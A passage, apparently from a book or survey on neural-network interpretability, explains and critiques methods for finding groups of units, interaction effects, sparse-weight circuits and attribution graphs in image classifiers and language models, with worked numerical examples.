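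The program starts from the output, so in the first rules it finds, X is a set of classes and Y is a set of units in the last hidden layer. These rules run in the opposite direction to the network's computation, and reversing them can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose a group of units is on for 90% of photographs of pugs and 5% of all other photographs. "Pug → these units" is a good rule. But if pugs are one of 1,000 equally common classes, only about 2% of the photographs that turn the units on show a pug.

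Real activations are noisy, so ExplaiNN lets a rule apply when only some of the units in X are on, and hold when only some of those in Y are. Each side is an M-of-N condition, such as "at least 4 of these 5". If M is 1 for X, any one member is enough, which suits classes because each photograph belongs to only one.

Fischer and colleagues keep the set of rules that describes the recorded activations in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to state the rules. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 photographs show pugs, and five units are on for exactly those 50. Listing the photographs that turn on one unit takes about 282 bits, so listing them separately for all five takes about 1,410. If we already know which photographs show pugs, the rule "pug → these five units" replaces those lists and takes only about 100 bits to state. A rule about units that are active together only by chance would usually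 save fewer bits than it takes to state.

The program can't try every rule. Two layers of only ten units have more than a million possible pairs of X and Y, and it has to choose among sets of such rules. It therefore uses a greedy search, which always takes the best next step and doesn't plan ahead:

1. For each unit in the second layer, list the units or classes in the first that most reliably go with it.
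2. Try the first item on the list, then the first two, and so on, with every possible threshold. Keep the rule that shortens the description most.
3. Merge rules whose left sides are similar, if this shortens the description further.
4. Stop when no merger helps.

ExplaiNN's search isn't guaranteed to find the best set of rules. But when Fischer and colleagues hid up to 500 rules in artificial data, it found most of them and added few false ones, even with heavy noise. This is good evidence that ExplaiNN finds co-activation where it exists.

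### What the rules show about an image classifier

Fischer and colleagues' main example is VGG-S, a network trained on ImageNet. One rule links seven breeds of dog, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five units in the last hidden layer. To see what the units respond to, the researchers generated an image that activates all five. It resembles the characteristic face of these breeds. Images generated for individual units reveal little, so someone who inspected only single units would probably have missed the pattern.

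Other rules separate similar classes. Some units are associated with both Siberian huskies and malamutes, and the image for these units shows features common to both breeds. A second group of units is associated only with huskies, and its image shows a more sharply defined head. A third is associated only with malamutes, and its image shows fluffier fur. For Great Danes, the program found three rules whose images look like three varieties of the breed.

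ExplaiNN can also chain rules. It uses the units it found in the last hidden layer as the left side of new rules about the layer before it, and repeats this until it reaches a convolutional layer. For totem poles, the two later layers gave images that resemble carved animals. In the convolutional layer, groups of units responded to vertical structures in the centre of the picture or to roof-like shapes at the top. A chain for a set of dog breeds led to side views of animals, with paws at the bottom and clouds at the top. Fischer and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, because many of the training photographs show these dogs from the side.

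Each link in these chains shows only that two groups of units are active together, so the chains may not explain how the network reaches its answer. One group might activate the other, or both might respond to something earlier in the network. ExplaiNN can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the weights when it looks for rules.

In one test, Fischer and colleagues changed the network itself. For each class, they took all the units in the last hidden layer that the rules linked to it and set the weights from those units to the class to 0. Accuracy on the class fell sharply, in most cases to 0, and the network often chose a closely related class instead, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell or "monastery" for a palace. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights into the class reduced accuracy much less.

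The rules therefore pick out units that matter for the class, but the comparison may overstate how well they do this. The random weights match the others in number but not in strength. If 10% of the units are on for a typical photograph, then on average only 0.5 of every five random weights comes from a unit that is on, and removing the rest changes nothing. Removing the weights of almost any five units that are usually on for the class would have a larger effect. A stricter comparison would remove random weights that contribute as much to the class's score as the ones the rules pick out.

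A fall to 0 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the network stops choosing a class as soon as any of the other 999 scores higher, and a similar class may have been just behind. Because the researchers removed all the weights for a class at once, the test can't show whether the units were redundant, all necessary or additive.

ExplaiNN returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, depending on the network and layer. That is far fewer than the millions older rule-mining programs produce, but reading 3,000 at one minute each would still take 50 hours. The rules refer to unnamed units, which readers must interpret from the generated images. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves "room for interpretation". Borowski and colleagues found that such images are less helpful than ordinary photographs for predicting a unit's activation, though they tested parts of a different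 network and showed images for one part at a time.

### Groups with a measured influence on each other

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, form groups by what units respond to and then measure how much one group influences another. Their method explains one class at a time. It starts from the output unit for that class and works back through the layers:

1. Cut photographs of the class into about 2,500 overlapping patches of different sizes, and find the 50 that activate the target unit most.
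2. Look for the 16 units in the previous layer whose removal would change this set of 50 patches the most. Cao and colleagues call these the target's core concept neurons.
3. Sort each core unit's own top 50 patches into sets of similar patches. A polysemantic unit has several sets.
4. Put core units in the same group if they have similar sets.
5. Calculate how strongly each group influences the groups in the next layer.

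A unit can belong to several groups. If unit 1 responds to petals and wheels, unit 2 to petals and unit 3 to wheels, then units 1 and 2 form a petal group, and units 1 and 3 form a wheel group. A person can therefore use polysemantic units (those that respond to several different things) in an explanation without giving each one a single name.

An exact search in the second step is impossible because a layer of 2,048 units has more than 10³⁹ sets of 16. Cao and colleagues instead give each unit an importance score. They raise the unit's activation from 0 to its actual value in 50 increments, measure how sensitive the target is to the activation at each one, and multiply the average sensitivity by the actual activation. They keep the 16 units with the largest scores, positive or negative. To measure one group's influence on another, they convert the scores into shares of the total and add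 the shares over the units in the two groups.

The table of interaction effects shows a weakness in scoring units one at a time. If X and Y are redundant, raising X from 0 to 1 while Y stays on doesn't change the output, so X gets a score of 0. Y gets 0 for the same reason, even though removing both would eliminate the whole output.

Cao and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing units. For single units, the correlation between the score and the change in the target's top patches was always above 0.6, and in some layers it was almost perfect. For groups of units, they summed the scores, and the correlation weakened as the groups grew to 50 units. Interactions between units would cause such a decline, because a sum leaves them out, but a limit on how much a set of 50 patches can change might also cause it.

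They also compared their 16 units with the 16 that have the largest weights into the target. Removing their units changed more of the target's top 50 patches, but the difference was only about four patches in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. So for neighbouring layers, connection strength is almost as good a guide as the more elaborate score, but the score also works for layers that aren't neighbours.

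Cao and colleagues tested whether the core units matter for the network's decisions by removing them for 50 classes, and also by removing everything else. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to 0 without the core units, while removing the same number of random units had hardly any effect. Keeping only the core units preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. This second test is valuable because it checks whether the core units are sufficient. But the random units again matched the core units only in number, and the results became unstable when fewer than 16 core units were kept per target.

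The most useful demonstration concerns photographs that ResNet-50 wrongly classifies as bees. Earlier researchers had noticed that the captions of such photographs often mention flowers, which is only a correlation. Cao and colleagues found three groups of units in a late layer, one each for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the misclassified photographs strongly activated the petal and background groups. Removing the units in those groups stopped the network from classifying the photographs as bees, whereas removing random units made little difference.

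Removing a group gives better evidence than the captions, because it changes the network. But a unit in the petal group may also belong to the bee group, so removing one group can damage the other. Cao and colleagues partly address this by removing each group and finding the pictures whose score for "bee" fell most. For the petal group, these pictures contained petals.

The experiment also doesn't show how the units in a group combine. To measure how active a group is, Cao and colleagues take the geometric mean of its units' activations, each as a share of that unit's maximum. If four units are at 0.8 and a fifth is at 0.001, the result is only about 0.2. This measure treats every unit as necessary, but the units might equally be redundant, and the group could still function with one of them off. Removing the units separately and together would show which is true.

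Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, name each group from its patches. For great white sharks, GPT-4o also described how visual features in one layer combine into those of the next. The names are based on each unit's highest activations, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. Oikarinen and Weng's results suggest this limitation is serious, since most of a unit's effect on the network comes from lower activations.

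### Communities of units

Another way to find groups is to represent the units as a graph and look for clusters. In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) selected the 50 units in a layer with the highest average activation for each class. They gave two units a stronger connection the more often both exceeded their own average activations for inputs of the same class. A standard program then divided the graph into communities, sets of units with more connections to each other than to the rest.

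During training on handwritten digits, the units became more specialised. In one layer, the number of selected units that were on only one digit's list rose from 110 at the first checkpoint to 156 at the last. Mostafa and Mondal also measured modularity, which compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected by chance. When they grouped the units by digit, modularity in the second layer rose with accuracy (a correlation of about 0.77). In a network trained on randomly assigned labels, which it couldn't learn, the same correlation was between 0.36 and 0.48.

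The comparison with random labels suggests that the communities are related to learning the task. But anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, and in some layers of the other networks the relation was weak or negative. The connections in this graph also represent only co-activation, not the network's weights. Since Mostafa and Mondal didn't remove any units, their results don't show that the units in a community have a joint effect.

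### Combinations of inputs instead of units

Interaction effects can also describe a network's inputs. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) explain one output at a time by hiding parts of the input, such as words or patches of a photograph, and then writing the output as a sum of AND effects and OR effects. An AND effect counts toward the sum if all of its inputs are visible, and an OR effect counts if at least one is.

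The lamp network shows how this works. Suppose both switches are up, and we "hide" a switch by putting it down. The output is 0 with both switches visible, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. For a pair of inputs,

AND effect = output with both − output with the first only − output with the second only + output with neither

This is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is the interaction effect of the two switches with the sign reversed. The complete description also includes each switch's own effect, so it has three terms, 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for "A and B". With OR effects we need only two terms, 1 for "A or B" and −1 for "A and B". Together they express the rule that the lamp is lit if A or B is up, but not both.

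Larger sets of inputs also have AND effects, which we calculate by adding and subtracting outputs in the same way. If we keep all the effects, their sum matches the output whichever inputs are hidden. This is true of any function, so an exact match is not evidence about the network. The important claim is that a few effects are enough to match the output.

With ten inputs there are 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible inputs and 2,048 possible effects, so many different sums of effects fit the same outputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes how researchers choose among these sums. They split each output into a part for AND effects and a part for OR effects, and adjust the split until the total size of the effects is as small as possible. The descriptions are therefore short partly because the procedure is designed to find short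 ones. It can't always find one, however, because 100 effects could not in general match 1,024 unrelated numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion weights and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. The average number of effects large enough to matter ranged from about 10 to 79, depending on the network. When the researchers hid inputs in every possible combination, the 100 largest effects accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs. This is strong evidence that the networks respond to these changes in much simpler ways than they could have.

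Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this happens. It assumes that the average output for a given number of visible inputs rises as that number grows, and that it doesn't change too abruptly. A network that detects whether an odd number of inputs are on violates the first assumption, because its output alternates between 0 and 1 as inputs appear. With ten inputs, it has 1,023 nonzero AND effects.

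The argument doesn't fully prove that few effects are enough. Averages can hide many large effects if positive and negative ones cancel out, so the limit on their number depends on how much they cancel. Zhang and colleagues measured the cancellation in real networks and found it moderate for most inputs, but they didn't derive it. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) summarises an earlier proof by Ren and others, which assumes that combinations of very many inputs have little or no effect. This assumption removes many of the possible effects from the start.

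### Objections to the AND and OR description

The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so researchers usually select about ten inputs and leave the rest visible. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) acknowledges that the effects then describe only how the network handles the selected inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' main test on photographs, 15 of the 25 blocks in each picture always stayed visible. If the decision depended mainly on those blocks, the list of effects would not show it.

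*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little noise in the output can also change the effects considerably, especially for large sets of inputs. Calculating the AND effect of ten inputs involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so errors of 0.001 in each could add up to about 1. Researchers therefore estimate the noise and remove it, which is another adjustment that can shorten the description.

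Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, object that "and" and "or" can't express every logical relationship without "not". Leaving out "not" affects readability more than accuracy, because effects can be negative. "B but not A" becomes an effect of 1 for B and −1 for "A and B", which the reader has to combine. Their method instead scores any logical formula, including ones with "not", by adding up the contributions of all the sets of inputs for which the formula is true. For the sentence "That was not bad", which their network correctly rated as positive, an ordinary method gave high relevance to both "not" and "bad". Their method gave high relevance to the combination and little to either word without the other.

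*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that a large effect represents a meaningful concept, and offers experimental evidence instead. Some of the best evidence is that the same effects recur across photographs. Zhang and colleagues divided photographs of people with glasses into nine named parts, such as the nose and the left eye. A list of 100 common effects covered 83% of the large effects in a typical photograph, while a random list of that length would be expected to cover roughly 10%. For motorbikes, the list of common effects covered 69%.

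The effects recurred less often across two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of a dataset. Effects that both networks shared made up 43% of the total positive effect and 32% of the negative. The share was above 70% for single inputs but about 33% for combinations of six. Simple effects may therefore reflect something general about the task, while many of the complicated ones depend on the particular network and its training data.

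Even with a short list, a reader may have to add up 79 effects to account for one output, and each input has its own list. Zhang and colleagues say that other descriptions are possible and that the effects are not fully equivalent to what the network computes.

They also regard it as an advantage that the effects belong to the whole network and not to particular units, because effects carry over between networks more readily than units do. But this means the method can't distinguish the two lamp networks, which have the same four outputs and therefore the same AND and OR effects.

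## Circuits in networks trained with few connections

Most methods for finding groups of units start from a finished network, in which nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. González and colleagues instead removed connections from small networks, and the rules for their units became much shorter. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI apply a similar idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). If training forces most weights to be 0, a behaviour may depend on so few parts that a person can read all of them.

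Their models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Each layer reads from these channels and adds to them. Some layers consist of ordinary units, which work on one token at a time, and others consist of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

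### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each weight matrix and set the rest to 0. Over the first half of training, they reduced the number they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit can then read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

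The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For example, the network has to choose between a single and a double quote to close a string, or decide from an earlier line whether a variable is a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can still do it. The components are units, attention channels (the individual numbers an attention head calculates), and the places where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. A connection is a nonzero weight between two components. The program gives every component a gate, and closing the gate fixes the component at its average activation over the training data. The program then adjusts the gates to make both the circuit and its errors small. The same gates apply to every example, so the circuit explains the whole task and not a single decision.

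The program measures error by the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the right token. Gao and colleagues usually aimed for an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

A circuit is sufficient if the network still does the task when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average. The pruning program searches for circuits with this property, so it is expected to find them. Gao and colleagues separately tested whether the circuits were also necessary, meaning that the network fails without them. When they fixed only the circuit and left everything else working, performance fell sharply.

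They also pruned ordinary dense models, in which almost all weights are nonzero. At the same loss on a task, circuits in the sparse model had on average about 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string has 12 components and 9 connections, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw all of them. It works in two steps:

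1. In the first layer of units, one unit detects opening quotes of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
2. In a later layer, an attention head finds the opening quote and copies the second unit's activation from there to the last token. A positive number favours a double closing quote and a negative number favours a single one.

To find the quote, the head compares a number at the last token, the query, with a number at each earlier token, the key. The better they match, the more the head copies of a third number at the earlier token, the value. The query here is always positive, the key comes from the first unit and the value comes from the second. In simplified numbers:

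| Earlier token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Someone who understands this circuit can predict what happens when a part of it changes. If we reverse the sign of the value, the network should choose the wrong quote. If we hold the key constant, the head can no longer pick out the opening quote and copies a little from every token. But the value is 0 at every token except the opening quote, so the head should still output a weaker version of the right answer.

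The circuit is therefore small enough to follow and has parts whose meanings can be understood, at least for a reader who knows some Python and how attention works. Few of the rules extracted for hidden units had both qualities.

### A circuit that counts brackets

In another task, the network has to end a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or with two if it is a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps:

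1. Several channels mark each opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives every token so far the same weight, so what it copies is the average of these marks. This average serves as the network's measure of depth.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and favours two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the number of tokens. The table shows this with invented numbers, where each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

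| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two mistakes, and the network made both. It closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and a comment with unmatched brackets caused it to close a flat list with two. They tested the long lists on the unpruned network, and the mistakes varied with the size of the activation that holds the average.

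The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit or a plausible description, because it concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit and could have been wrong. Dense models of similar ability were vulnerable to the same attack, so they may also use an average. The shared mistake doesn't establish this, since other mechanisms could also get worse on long lists.

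The three-step description is simpler than what the pruning program returned because Gao and colleagues removed some components by hand and increased the activations of others to compensate. One later attention layer seemed only to amplify the average. Replacing its contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier one raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely, so the layer is mostly but not completely redundant. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

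### What the size of a circuit leaves out

Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". To check whether their circuits made sense, they interpreted three by hand, the two above and one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Each took a researcher about a day. They chose these tasks because they looked simple, so each of the other 17 would probably take longer. They also didn't test whether anyone outside the team could use the descriptions to predict what the network does.

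A small circuit can also misrepresent the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories. The main result mostly held up, since the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, though their advantage was weaker on a third. But Drori also found several ways in which the circuits misrepresented the models.

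One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after the same words with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is reassuring, but a method that can find circuits for tasks a network has no reason to perform can also find false explanations of its actual behavior.

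A reply to Drori's post suggests how this can happen. A large network contains many components whose effects cancel out, and pruning can remove one side of the cancellation. Suppose that units P, Q and R all have an activation of 1 for a male name and −1 for a female name, with an average of 0, and that

output = P − Q + R

| Units left working | Output, male name | Output, female name |
|---|---|---|
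| P, Q and R | 1 | −1 |
| P only | 1 | −1 |
| Q and R only | 0 | 0 |

P is both sufficient on its own and necessary, because without it the output no longer depends on the name. But the same is true of R. A reader who sees a circuit with only P will not learn that two other units affect every answer. If R didn't exist, the complete network would output 0 for every name, but pruning could still produce a working circuit by keeping P and holding Q constant.

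The reply proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which components outside the circuit to hold fixed and which to leave working. Here the adversary would hold R fixed and leave Q working. P and Q would then cancel out, and the supposed circuit would fail the test.

Drori also compared components before and after pruning. In the circuit for "he" and "she", a head copied equally from every token, which still produced the answer because the values were close to 0 except at the name. In the complete model, the same head concentrated on the name, an important step that the circuit left out. In another circuit, a component distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

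The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but the two people were of opposite sexes in all the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the sex of the first person or taking the opposite of the second person's. The complete model was right on 81% of sentences where both people were the same sex, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these found only the circuit that uses the second name, which gets nearly all the same-sex sentences wrong.

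These results are limited evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits. Drori fixed components at 0 instead of at their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. Even with averages, though, choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 components. Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault, not training with few weights, and recommends checking whether the sparse models keep their advantage under a stricter test.

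Gao and colleagues accept that their test is too lenient. A stricter test would replace the activations of each component outside the circuit with ones taken from random pieces of code, and in early trials they found this much harder to pass. The bracket circuit has further support because predictions based on it correctly identified mistakes by the full network, a kind of test the nonsense circuit could not pass.

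### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from single weights instead of tasks. They ask whether a short description can tell us when a weight matters, over all the kinds of text a model was trained on. A program produces and tests the description in four steps:

1. Set the weight to 0, run the model on a sample of text, and measure how much the prediction changes at each token.
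2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Give these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes 100 candidate descriptions. Each is a short Python function that answers yes or no for any token, such as "is this token 'import' or 'from'?"
4. Score the candidates and keep the best.

The score depends on two quantities. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears if the weight is restored only where the description says yes. The inverse is the share that disappears if the weight is restored only where the description says no. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse:

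score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the total loss on a text by 100. Restoring it only on the tokens the description selects reduces the increase to 10, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it only on all the other tokens reduces the increase to 88, so the inverse is 12%. The score is 0.88, above the passing threshold of 0.75. The description must also select no more than half of the tokens. A description that selected a random half would score about 0.5.

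A language model given enough examples can find a pattern that holds only in those examples, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the descriptions on new text. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, they scored each description on ten further samples. A weight counts only if its description's average score passes the threshold and is reliably better than an uninformative description's. The table shows what share of the nonzero weights sampled from the layers of ordinary units pass.

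| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ratio between the sparse and dense models' rates grows as the test gets stricter. Without testing on new text, the dense models would have seemed about a third as interpretable as the best sparse one, but most of the dense models' descriptions fit only the sample that produced them. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These match the middle column, so they understate the difference.

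Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they were trained on the same stories. The model from Gao and colleagues was trained on Python, which relies heavily on a few keywords and symbols, while Pythia was trained on a broad mixture of text. Part of the gap may come from the measurement. A single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, and a small effect is hard to distinguish from noise. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had robust descriptions, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects to test.

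The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Replacing Gemini with other models changed the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. A better model or a richer language for descriptions might therefore raise the 15% figure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that weights equal to 0 need no explanation, so most of the parameters in a sparse model are accounted for. But only the nonzero weights affect the network's output, and 85% or more of them have no robust description.

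Such a description shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. Someone who learns that a weight matters at the word "import" still doesn't know which next words it makes more likely. The study also didn't involve human readers, so it doesn't show whether people could combine such descriptions to follow a network's decision.

### Why a part can be clear in one task and unclear elsewhere

Gao and colleagues could explain every connection in the circuit for the string task, but most single weights have no description that holds reliably across all text. One reason is that a task contains only a small selection of inputs. If a unit that distinguishes the two kinds of quote is also active for the word "return", the label "type of quote" still describes it perfectly in a task without that word. The units in BERT whose theme seemed to change from one collection of texts to another had a similar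 problem.

A task may use only some of the connections that its circuit's components have. The two units and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked the string circuit's components on all their training data and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the string circuit could perhaps be understood without examples from the task, but the bracket circuit probably could not.

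A weight may also have a clear purpose that a description of single tokens can't express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a weight that stops the network from closing a string too early. It matters only when a string is open, which nobody can tell from the current token alone. The best description limited to that token scored −0.98, but one that could refer to the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Their descriptions still can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may have failed the test only because the descriptions couldn't express what they do.

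Single weights can also reveal distinctions that a name for the whole unit hides. In Drori's sparse model, one unit is active for verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Of the 20 inputs with the most influential weights, six respond to such verbs and raise the unit's activation, three respond to verbs of thought, such as "believed", and lower it, and seven respond mainly to commas and full stops. "Verb of speech" reasonably summarizes when the unit is active, but understanding how the network separates "said" from "thought" requires looking at the weights.

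### The cost of having few connections

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the difference but not eliminate it, so they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

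If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to 0 makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger.

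The tasks are also very simple, and some of the training data was code written to be especially simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would give "extremely large and complicated circuits" even if everything went well. They also accept that some abilities may have no simple description. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this is true of networks in general.

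### Early attempts to reach ordinary networks

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They then changed one channel in the sparse model, so that a double quote looked like a single one, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

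This shows that the bridge can find where the dense model stores the type of quote. The two models could still process that information differently, because the change would have the same effect as long as they stored it in corresponding places.

Later projects start with an ordinary model and make parts of it sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained models of up to 7 billion weights so that their attention heads copy information between far fewer pairs of tokens. Only 0.2% to 0.4% of these links remained, while the loss rose slightly (from 2.25 to about 2.29 in the largest model). Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But the components of these circuits are whole heads and whole layers of units, so the circuits don't show what happens inside each component.

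In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave most of the original model in place. They replace a table of weights with the product of two tables that are mostly zeros, and treat each link between the two as a component. After they did this throughout GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and adjusted the remaining weights, it predicted text as well as a sparse model trained from scratch. This took 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, so those circuits were not necessary. But only about 68% of that model's weights were 0, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the comparison is weak evidence about much sparser training.

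Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model to concentrate one chosen behaviour in as few connections as possible. Over four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best method that leaves the weights unchanged. Only small circuits can be tested exhaustively. For a circuit with 13 connections, a computer can try all 8,192 subsets to see whether fewer connections would do. Of 19 circuits tested this way, 11 needed every connection and 8 contained connections that could be removed. The components are again whole heads and layers, and the circuit belongs to the retrained model, which may work differently inside from the original. Senthil Kumar trains it to give the same outputs as the original, but the two lamp networks also gave the same outputs for every position of the switches while working differently inside.

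## Tracing decisions through ordinary language models

Training a language model with few connections makes its circuits small, but it is too expensive for the most capable models and doesn't explain models already in use. Researchers at Anthropic instead leave the model as it is and explain one answer at a time with an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are mostly features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

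### A replacement for the model's units

Units in language models are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of units with features that are easier to read. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer. If the weighted sum of what it reads is above a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

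error in imitating the layers' outputs + penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

Substituting the transcoder for the units gives a replacement model. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This figure excludes the easiest cases, where the original predicted the token with more than 80% confidence.

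Because a replacement model that differs from the original so often is a poor basis for explanations, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the original model's output and the replacement's as a constant, called an error node. They also hold constant which tokens each attention head attends to and how strongly. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

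The error node makes the total match the layer's output on the original prompt, however bad the features are. Suppose a layer outputs 3.0 and the features supply only 2.4. The error node adds the missing 0.6. If a change to the prompt lowers the real output to 1.0 and the features now supply 1.5, adding the same 0.6 brings the total to 2.1, more than twice the right value. A perfect match on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the features work the same way as the model.

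### From features to a graph

With attention fixed, the input to a feature is an ordinary sum, which the researchers can divide exactly among its sources:

influence of feature S on feature T = activation of S × weight from S to T

The weight combines all the direct routes from S to T through the residual stream and the attention heads. The table shows invented inputs to a feature that is active for Texas.

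| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "Dallas" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature for "state" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |

The total is 2.0, so known features account for 75% of the input and the error node for 25%.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To prune it, a program converts the inputs of each node into shares of their total, ignoring plus and minus signs. It calculates a node's influence on the answer by multiplying the shares along each path from the node to the output and adding the results. It then keeps the nodes that supply about 80% of all influence, and the arrows that supply about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. An analyst then reads examples of text that activate each feature, labels the features, and groups those that play the same role.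 Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the kinds of group they needed.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

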